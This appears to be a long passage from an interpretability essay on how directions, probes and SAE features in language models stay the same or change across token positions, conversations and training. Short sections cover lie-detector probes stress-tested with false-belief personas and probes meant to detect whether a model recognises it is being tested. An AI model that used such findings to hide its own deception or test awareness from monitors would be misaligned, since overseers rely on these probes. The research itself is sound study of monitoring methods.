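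### One coordinate system for every position

If an MLP neuron reads along a direction v, and the normalised states at the 4th and 90th tokens both extend 3 units along v, then that component adds the same amount to the neuron's input at both tokens. The same matrices read the states at every position, so a rotation of the states at the 90th token alone couldn't be offset by changing the matrices without also affecting the 4th. All positions therefore share one set of axes, and directions found at two positions can be compared by cosine without first mapping one space onto the other. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order, do not change this, because they rotate the queries and keys inside attention and not the residual stream. On the direction criterion, v is one type of vehicle, with an occurrence at each token whose state extends along it.

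The same direction can have different effects at different token positions. Suppose the neuron fires only if its total input exceeds 5, and v supplies 3 units at both the 4th and 90th tokens. If other directions supply 3 units at the 4th token but only 1 at the 90th, the neuron fires only at the 4th. The effect also depends on attention. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so a state at an earlier position affects that prediction only if attention carries information forward from it. After the final layer's attention step, the earlier state can no longer affect the prediction.

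In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested which token positions mattered when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The prompt gave the text first and then the question. Fine-tuning had changed the models' answers, and Laubrock swapped internal states between earlier and later versions of two models to locate the change. From the middle layers onwards, swapping states at positions after the text transferred the change, while swapping states within the text did not. The same direction could therefore affect the answer differently at a word of the text than at a word of the question.

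### When attention makes a copy

Attention can copy information from an earlier token position to a later one. Suppose the state at the word "key" extends 4 units along a direction k, and an attention head at a later token gives that word a weight of 0.5. If the head's matrices leave k unchanged, the later token receives 2 units along k. If they map k to a perpendicular direction m of the same length, it receives 2 units along m. The state at "key" keeps its 4 units along k in both cases. What the later token receives comes from that state either way, but it has the same direction only in the first case.

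There is a good case for calling the first copy a new occurrence, because it has its own address and size, and a researcher can remove it while leaving the original in place. Its existence also depends on more than the original. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that late attention layers can copy a word such as a name only by attending to its context.

One could instead treat the original and the copy as a single vehicle that extends over two positions. English marks the plural on three words in "these keys are old", and a grammarian can reasonably describe this as one plural. Some information in language models seems to be spread out this way. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) attributes learning from examples in a prompt to output templates distributed over several positions. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe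 that combines positions can recover a signal that no single position retains, although this does not show that the model itself combines them.

The choice affects how we interpret a failed intervention. If changing the direction at one position has no effect, a researcher who treats each occurrence as a separate vehicle may conclude that this one plays no role in the computation. But if the occurrences form a single extended vehicle, the intervention changed only part of it. It therefore helps to change the positions separately and then together.

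### Tying the key to Ann

The sentences "Ann has the key, Bob has the map" and "Ann has the map, Bob has the key" contain the same names and objects, so a list of the directions for Ann, Bob, key and map would not tell them apart. To answer "What does Ann have?" about the first sentence, a model must tie the "key" direction to Ann, which researchers call binding.

An influential early account came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They proposed that the model adds a vector to each state to mark which pair it belongs to, and called this mark a binding ID. In our example, the parts of the four states that matter for the answer would be

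Ann: e(Ann) + p₁  key: a(key) + q₁

Bob: e(Bob) + p₂  map: a(map) + q₂

Here e and a give the vectors for people and objects, p₁ and q₁ mark the first pair, and p₂ and q₂ mark the second. The model answers a question about Ann by finding the object whose mark matches Ann's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which one person lived in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, and asked where each lived. They estimated the difference q₂ − q₁ from 500 samples, added it to the states for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. This should swap the marks without changing the countries. They did the same for the people, and measured how often the answers still matched the original text.

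| Change to the states | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' marks | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's marks | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The third exchange is the most informative, because two changes that each ruined the answers cancelled each other out. The marks also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, marks estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for the task's own marks and 0.33 for guessing. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way.

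If Ann and Bob each have a key, the two "key" states share the direction a(key) but have different marks. They play the same role in answering whether anyone has a key, but different roles in answering what Ann has. The marks raise a further problem for the direction criterion, because the account doesn't require p₁ and q₁ to point the same way. They count as one ID because the model matches them, so their sameness depends on causal role.

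### Looking back for the answer

The more recent *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the last token finds the right object. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each filled a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believed a container held. They found a process they call a lookback. Attention copies a reference, such as "first character", to two later tokens. One copy, the address, goes to the word for the drink, and the other, the pointer, goes to the end of the question. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and fetches the information stored beside the address. In our example, Ann's address would be at "key".

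They tested the last step by transplanting the last token's state from one story into another, which had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order. For example, the receiving story mentioned beer first and its correct answer was coffee, while the other story mentioned tea first and its correct answer was tea. When they transplanted the state from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". When they transplanted it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea". The earlier state therefore carried a reference to the first drink in a story, and the later state carried the drink itself.

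In another experiment that bears directly on extended vehicles, Prakash and colleagues used stories with a sentence about whether one character could see what the other did. They replaced the model's states with those from a version in which the character could see. At the sentence about seeing, replacing the states in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer. At the question and answer tokens, replacing them changed the answer after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when the states in both places were replaced at once.

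A test at one position would therefore have missed the mechanism in those layers. The address and the pointer work only together, as a lock and its key do, but they are still better described as two related vehicles than as one extended vehicle. They have different jobs and need not be exact copies, since they only have to match after attention's key and query matrices have transformed them.

A model can also refer to the same object in more than one way. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used the same kind of transplant in *Mixing Mechanisms* to distinguish three of these ways. The text that received the transplant was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the source text, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann.

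| Reference in the transplanted state | Predicted answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical: the item that goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive: the word "pie" | Pie |

With 20 groups of items, the positional reference controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them in the middle. A formula that mixed all three references matched the model's predicted probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. On ordinary text, all three lead to the same answer, so they are easy to mistake for one vehicle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds that attention's matching step has separate subspaces for order and word identity, and that changing both shifted attention more than changing either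 one alone.

The reflexive reference is needed because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model computes the state at "Ann" before it processes "key", so that state can never contain the information that Ann has the key. For the same reason, if Ann gives Bob the key later in the text, the earlier states cannot change, and any update has to appear at a later position.

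In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a text contained several changes, the models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than keeping a running record at each new word. Between the sentence and the question, there may be no state that represents Bob as having the key. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar for emotions. When a text described a calm friend and later referred to the friend as "her", the "calm" vector was weak at "her" in the early layers and rose in the later ones.

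### Moving a probe to another position

A probe trained at one position can fail at another even if the information is available at both. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to models' answers to trivia questions and trained probes on the state at that word to detect whether the label was right. They then applied the probes to the state at the end of the answer, without a label. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

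| Model | Trained and tested at the label | Trained at the label, tested at the answer's end | Trained and tested at the answer's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | Not significant | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | Not significant | 0.62 |

These figures are for non-linear probes. Two linear probes transferred weakly on Llama, at about 0.56, and none did on Qwen. The last column shows that the end of the answer did contain information about correctness. But the probes in the first two columns had learned to detect agreement between a label and an answer, and there was no label at that position. The failure may therefore reflect a difference in content as well as in vehicle.

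Changing the token does not always change the direction much. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth directions at the last token of prompts ending in a full stop or a colon and found high cosine similarities, especially in later layers. Both tokens ended the same request for a judgement, so they had a similar role. Counting tokens from the end is a poor way to match roles between models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the header before the assistant's reply has more tokens in Llama than in Gemma, so the third token from the end can be a different kind of token in each.

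A probe can also give a confident result where it has nothing to detect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on the last token of statements produced confident classifications at earlier words, before the statement had made any claim that could be true or false.

A probe for a relation can be nearly perfect at one token position without showing that the model has a general direction for that relation. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models to detect whether a person in a sentence, such as a doctor or a nurse, was the one who acted. At the end of the sentence, the probes were about 98% accurate for pairs of people they had been trained on, but only 28% accurate for a new pair. Guessing would give 50%, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to the probing setup. At the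 word for the person, accuracy for a new pair was 59–64%.

The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues transfer between speakers, but what they track depends on who is speaking. In conversations where the user and the assistant would be expected to show different emotions, the vectors' values at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their values at the colon before the assistant's reply. The values at the colon predicted those in the reply better (0.87) than the values at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

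It is simpler to say that the "sad" vector represents the current speaker as sad throughout than to say that its content changes from "the user is sad" to "the assistant is sad". The word "I" similarly follows one rule but refers to different people. This reading also fits the finding that vectors computed from the user's emotions on user turns were very similar to those computed from the assistant's emotions on assistant turns. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a character's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant then. The probe did well on held-out dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content. They found no good evidence of a persistent emotional state along one direction.

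### What averaging over positions assumes

Many probes average a text's states before measuring them. For a direction v and N tokens, this gives the same result as measuring every token and averaging the scores:

v · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N)/N = (v · h₁ + v · h₂ + … + v · h_N)/N

Averaging the scores assumes that v means the same thing at every position, and it gives each position equal weight. In a text of 20 tokens, a score of 10 at one token and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 0.5, and so does a score of 0.5 at every token. If v scores 3 on ten user tokens and −3 on ten assistant tokens, the average is 0, even though v was active at every token.

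Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors by averaging over all tokens from the 50th onwards. When they checked individual tokens, they found that the vectors were generally most active where the story expressed an emotion or gave grounds for inferring one. The average therefore produced a useful direction, but it did not show that the emotion was equally present at every word.

Other probes don't weight all tokens equally. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several, including probes that use only the last token, take the highest score at any token, or learn how much weight to give each token. Taking the highest score still assumes that the direction works at every token position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and took the highest score. This did worse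 than using the last token alone in all six comparisons, and for truthfulness it lowered the AUROC by up to 0.10. A direction fitted to all the tokens might have done better, but the study did not test one.

Averaging is especially unsuitable for binding. If the binding marks simply add to the states, as Feng and Steinhardt proposed, the four states for "Ann has the key, Bob has the map" sum to

e(Ann) + e(Bob) + a(key) + a(map) + p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂

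Exchanging the key and the map moves q₁ to "map" and q₂ to "key", which leaves the sum unchanged, so no probe could recover who has the key from the average of these four states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also describes a covariance probe, which uses products of the entries within each state before combining positions. These products include a(key) with q₁ in one sentence and with q₂ in the other, so they preserve the difference between the sentences, which averaging removes.

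## When the content of one direction changes with context

Researchers usually label a direction or a neuron after looking at one collection of texts, and the label may not fit others. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and took one final-layer state per sentence, at a special token before the first word. They call the 768 entries of this state neurons, but these are not the neurons inside an MLP. They then looked up the ten sentences in each collection with the highest value for a given entry.

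For entry 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have labeled the entry confidently.

Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for single entries, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. Across the four collections, an entry had 2.5 different patterns on average. But random directions did as well as single entries, with patterns in 82% of lists, so a coherent list of top examples is not evidence that a direction is a vehicle. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close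 together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. They distinguish global concept directions from dataset-level ones. Moving along a global direction makes a concept more common from any starting point, while a dataset-level direction works only in the region of one collection.

### A factuality direction during a conversation

The context can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some were generic questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, or about the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

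They added each question to the conversation twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the state at the answer. This let them measure both answers, whichever one the model would have given. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual. For question q and answer a, it gives the score

φ(q, a) = w · h(q, a) + b

where w is the probe's direction before scaling to length 1, and b is an offset. To summarise a set of questions, they calculated a margin:

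margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question i and aᵢ⁻ is the non-factual one. The offset b cancels, so the margin depends only on how the states for the two answers differ along w. Because w stays fixed throughout the conversation, a change in the margin's sign means that the two states have switched order along w.

Suppose there are two questions about chakras, the body's energy centres in Indian spiritual traditions. The first is whether a chakra can heal a broken bone (no), and the second is whether the idea of chakras comes from India (yes).

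| | Score of factual answer | Score of non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healing, before the conversation | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| India, before the conversation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Healing, after the conversation | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| India, after the conversation | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −1.5, although the factual answer about India still scores higher than the non-factual one. The margin can therefore be negative without every answer having flipped. It also stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount. Both answers about India now have negative scores, so the probe would classify both as non-factual.

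### Opposite day and the refitted direction

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers followed. Before the announcement, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions. The two groups began to mix after the announcement and had changed places by the end of the examples. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

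Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. That answer is normally the factual one, so they could not tell the two apart using the training questions. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions, still labelled by what was factually true, and refitted the regression. They also chose the layer that did best on held-out generic questions across contexts, including the conversations they planned to study. This gave the new direction a good chance of remaining stable.

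They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, but for questions on the conversation's topic it became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

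| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The correct answers about consciousness are debatable, since the scoring assumes, for example, that the model has no subjective experiences. The chakras questions are less ambiguous, and there the reversal was complete in the model's answers. It appeared about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first became reliably detectable, and continued through the later layers, so it did not depend on one choice of layer. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker effect, and the 4B version showed little change.

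Several variations help to identify the cause:

- When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin reversed much as it had in the replay.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After the model had written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model had somewhat more effect, but much less than the conversations.
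- When a user told the model at the end of the chakras conversation that it was under evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

They also tested steering, using a different direction that they fitted at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction made "yes" more likely with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation.

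### Three ways to read the reversal

The vehicle may stay the same while its content changes, so that the direction represents factuality at the start of the conversation and something else later. If so, we would expect generic and topical questions to be affected together, because the same direction scores both. We would also expect later parts of the model to respond differently to the same value along the direction.

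Alternatively, the direction may have a constant meaning that is relative to context. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a word's content from its character, the rule that gives its content in each context. For "I", the rule picks out the speaker, so "I am hungry" has a different content when Ann says it than when Bob does. A direction could similarly follow the rule "this answer is true according to the role the model is playing". This role-relative reading predicts that answers reverse wherever the role disagrees with the facts, and reverse back when the role changes.

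*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a simpler direction of this kind. The model reads that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, then reads a question about one of them. Subtracting the state for the question about Ruby from the state for the question about Simon gives a direction. It stays the same when other names replace Ruby and Simon, but reverses when Simon's fact comes first. It is simpler to say that the direction means "the second person mentioned, not the first", like "the latter" in English. If it meant "Simon, not Ruby" here, its content would be different in every text.

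The remaining possibility is that the probe never isolated one vehicle. Suppose the model has a direction f for factual answers and a perpendicular direction r for answers that suit the current role, and the regression finds the mixture w = 0.6f + 0.8r. In the training questions, factual answers have a component of 1 along both directions and false answers have −1, so they score 1.4 and −1.4, a difference of 2.8. After the chakras conversation, the factual answer to a topical question still has a component of 1 along f, but now has −1 along r. It scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while the false answer scores 0.2. The difference is now −0.4, although neither f nor r has changed its content. Generic questions keep their difference of 2.8, because factual answers to them still suit the role.

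The changed-content reading fits the main results worst. To explain why generic facts stayed stable, the new content would have to apply only to the topic of the conversation. In the scripted argument, it would also have to change with every message. The steering result gives this reading some support, since the same intervention had opposite effects in different contexts. But the steering experiment used a different direction at a different token, and the effect reversed in only one of the two conversations.

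Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, which fits the argument between the two copies and the weak effect of stories. But a mixed probe would produce the same pattern if part of the mixture depends on the role. The opposite-day refit does not rule this out, because it removes the influence of r only if the opposite-day prompt also reverses r, and the model might treat opposite day as a game that leaves the role's opinions unchanged.

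### Probes that keep their sign

Researchers can distinguish the role-relative reading from the mixed-probe reading by looking for a direction that tracks the facts whatever the role. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using three models, including Gemma 3 27B. They gave the models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, an astronomer who believes the sun orbits the Earth, and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. They then placed the truthful answer and the persona's answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting which prompt was used.

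Two more tests separate truth from other properties. In one, the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and the prompt doesn't specify whether this person would say so. In the other, the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

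| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Private false belief | Wrong answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.601 | 0.000 |
| True and false statements | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| The same, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

In a forced-opposite question, the prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers label "Yes" as truthful, although it disobeys the prompt. One probe had always ranked the privately believed falsehood above the truth, but adding such questions made it almost always rank the truth higher. The model's states therefore contain factual information that the persona does not reverse, and some earlier probes followed a different direction.

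This is good evidence for the mixed-probe reading of those earlier probes. It is weaker evidence about Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction, because their margin still reversed even though their opposite-day examples resemble the forced-opposite questions. Von Klinski and colleagues read the state at the marker that ends the model's turn, not at the word "Yes" or "No", and used only single-turn conversations. Their probe might also fail after a long conversation about chakras. It did much worse with the wizard on Gemma 3, where its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.693.

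Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on false statements that a historical figure such as Darwin would have believed (for instance, that light travels through an invisible ether) and false statements that the figure would have rejected. When given a persona prompt, the model always identified itself as the figure. The statements that the figure would have believed scored only slightly higher on a truth probe than the others and did not move to the true side. The direction that separated the two kinds of false statement had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. This fits a model with nearly perpendicular directions for f and r, although the second direction might reflect how plausible a statement sounds.

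A probe's direction can depend strongly on its training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined directions that are supposed to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37, and just 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. All 36 directions would have the same label if they were named after the concept their prompts announce.

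Truth probes have similar problems. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that in early layers the main direction separating true from false statements gives the opposite result for negated sentences, while in the middle layers a general truth direction becomes dominant. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth can shift the sentence's representation along such a direction. But shifting a premise's representation along the direction also shifted the representations of related conclusions, so the direction had a causal role.

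Some probes keep the same direction through long conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using conversations where the model had instructions to be at one extreme or the other. In turns 2 to 10, the probes still ordered the extremes correctly in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the separation was significant in 31. For interest and impulsivity, the separation was smaller than in the first turn. The role-relative reading would not predict a reversal here, because these conversations did not involve a role whose opinions conflicted with the facts.

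### An experiment to separate the readings

A more decisive experiment would replay the conversations used by Lampinen and colleagues and measure three directions at the same token. The first would be their w. The second, f, would come from training examples in which the role contradicts the facts as often as it agrees with them, across many roles and long conversations. The third, r, would predict which answers the role accepts. The role should also dispute a few randomly chosen generic facts, so that topic and role no longer coincide.

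If w is a mixture of f and r, f should keep its sign while r reverses, and the change in w should match how much of each it contains. If no amount of varied training produces a stable f, that result would favour the role-relative reading, though the model could still represent the facts non-linearly. In either case, only the generic facts that the role disputes should reverse along r.

An intervention is needed to test the changed-content reading, because these measurements show where states lie but not how the model uses them. Lampinen and colleagues recorded their states after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the direction affected the answer. A researcher could change the extent along w at the answer and then challenge the model by asking "Are you sure?", as Sturgeon and colleagues did. Suppose that at the start of the conversation, a higher value makes the model more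 likely to stand by its answer. If it has the same effect at the end, the direction has kept its causal role even though different answers now score highly. If the effect reverses, the changed-content reading becomes much more plausible.

### Structures that a prompt creates

A prompt can also give familiar words new relations to each other. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "car" and "bird" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, without showing it the grid. As the list grew, the model's average states for the words came to match the layout of the grid, and the model began to predict valid next words.

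To measure this, they added the squared distances between the states of all neighbouring words:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Suppose the states for the chain "apple", "car", "bird" initially lie at 0, 4 and 1 on a line. E, the sum of the squared distances between neighbors in the chain, is then 16 + 9 = 25. If the states move to 0, 1 and 2, E falls to 1 + 1 = 2. E would also fall if all the words moved to one point, but in the experiments they remained distinct. E reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

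The states for these words are no longer the same vehicles as at the start by the geometric criterion, because their distances to each other have changed. But the directions in the residual stream need not have new contents. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual ring from Monday to Sunday remained in the two dimensions with the most variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order in its predictions. The context seems to have added a new structure alongside the old one.

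Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, found the same arrangement when a prompt mixed walks on two graphs. The model encoded both graphs at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Transplanting late-layer states almost completely transferred the preference for one graph, which shows that these states affect the model's predictions. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that when a prompt contradicts relations learned in training, the structure that controls the model's behaviour follows the prompt.

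*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the reorganisation but found that models often could not use the new representations for other purposes. Two states can therefore have the same geometry but different causal roles.

### What dictionaries assume about time

An SAE applies the same encoder and decoder at every token, and researchers usually give each latent one label for a whole text. Lampinen and colleagues argue that this assumes a stable meaning, and cite Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, in support. Lubana and colleagues make a related but different argument. The SAE's penalty is a sum over tokens, λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T), where R measures how active the latents are. If we interpret training as a search for the most probable latents, this sum corresponds to the prior probability

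P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Factorising the probability in this way assumes that the latents at each token are independent of those at other tokens, and that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout the text. Lubana and colleagues found that real activations violate both assumptions. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations varied along more dimensions later in a text.

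A latent can keep the same meaning even when its activations are not independent over time. A latent for French, for example, might be active for 300 tokens in a row and mean "French" at every one of them. But the mismatch between the SAE's independence assumption and the data does affect how many vehicles the SAE appears to find. Lubana and colleagues prove that if states vary along at least as many dimensions as the SAE has latents to use, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of latents even for some neighbouring states. A researcher could then mistake one smoothly varying structure for several separate features.

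Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each state, and describes the rest with sparse latents. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, ordinary SAE latents grouped the words according to the misleading first reading, while the predicted part grouped them correctly. The predicted part also recovered the graph from the task of Park and colleagues much more clearly than SAE latents did. When Lubana and colleagues replaced the predicted part with the version for another word in the graph, the model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words, compared with none when they made the same replacement with SAE latents.

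## What happens to features during training and fine-tuning

While a language model processes a conversation, its weights stay the same, so any change in its representations comes from the context. Pretraining, which starts from random weights, and later fine-tuning both change the weights. Researchers can follow these changes by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved during training. Each checkpoint develops from the previous one, so there is a natural way to line up their residual streams. Lining them up doesn't determine which features are the same, because a model can represent sadness along different directions, or with different neurons, at two checkpoints.

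### Firing patterns settle before directions

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the pretraining of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They chose seven checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the final weights at step 143,000, and trained a separate SAE for each of four layers at every checkpoint. They matched latents between neighbouring checkpoints by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation between activations at 20,000 token positions. They kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

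They call a latent a persistent carrier if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, 73% of which were already present at step 1,000, and Pythia-410M had 49, 59% of which were present by then. Step 1,000 is less than 1% of the way through training, and Pythia-160M still predicted text poorly at that point.

At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already correlated highly with their final ones, but their decoder directions resembled the final ones little more than random directions would. The directions approached their final values only over the rest of training. A carrier therefore counts as the same feature from about step 1,000 if we individuate features by their firing patterns, but only from much later if we individuate them by direction.

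The result applies to a small and unusual group. Only 51 of the 2,408 latents active in Pythia-160M at the end of training were carriers. Among latents with the most varied firing at step 1,000, 43% survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those with the least varied firing. The carriers' stability is also partly a result of selection, since Stecher and colleagues chose latents whose firing patterns matched from one checkpoint to the next. They did not select for direction, so the contrast between the two criteria may be smaller in latents chosen some other way. Separately trained SAEs can also learn different directions from the same states, so comparing two SAEs for a single checkpoint would show how much of the apparent movement comes from the SAEs.

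In the last layer that Stecher and colleagues studied in Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, but this is weak evidence that the model lost the corresponding features. The model's predictions kept improving over this period. The layer's states had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the SAE captured them so badly that replacing them with its reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training hardly changed the number of active latents.

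### Old directions in a finished model

Stecher and colleagues tested how much the finished models depend on the carriers. They removed all the carriers' contributions from the four layers at once and measured how much prediction loss rose above its level with unaltered SAE reconstructions. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of other latents. Some were as general as the carriers, in that many narrower latents fired on the same tokens, but had shorter histories. Others had no narrower latents beneath them. In two further tests, they kept the carriers but reset either their decoder or their encoder directions to those from step 1,000.

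| Change to the SAEs of the finished model | Added loss, Pythia-160M | Added loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove equally general latents with shorter histories | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove latents with none beneath them | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Restore the carriers' old decoder directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore the carriers' old encoder directions | 0.58 | 0.44 |

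Losses are in nats. An added loss of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token falls to 41% of what it was. For Pythia-160M, the confidence intervals for the first two rows overlap, so only Pythia-410M clearly shows that a long history makes a difference. The carriers that matter most also lack recognisable meanings. In Pythia-160M, removing the 32 carriers with reasonably clear labels added 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and similar debris, added 0.91.

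Stecher and colleagues infer from the decoder test that most of the carriers' importance depends on the later adjustment of their directions. But restoring the old directions did slightly more damage than removing the carriers altogether, and simple geometry can explain this. Suppose a carrier contributes 10 units along a direction u, and its old direction v has a cosine of c with u. Removing the contribution changes the state by a squared distance of 10² = 100. Replacing it with 10 units along v changes the state by

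|10u − 10v|² = 200(1 − c)

If the two directions are perpendicular, the change is 200, twice as large. Restoring an old direction changes the state more than removing the contribution does whenever c is below 0.5. Restoring removes a contribution that later layers use and adds one that they may process incorrectly.

The test therefore shows that the finished model depends on these contributions lying along directions its later layers can read. It doesn't show that the carriers' directions changed relative to the rest of the model, because the old directions would also fail if training had only rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted the weight matrices to match. The encoder results suggest that such a change of coordinates may be part of the explanation. The carriers' firing patterns had hardly changed since step 1,000, yet their old encoder directions no longer worked well, so the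 same information must have been readable along different directions.

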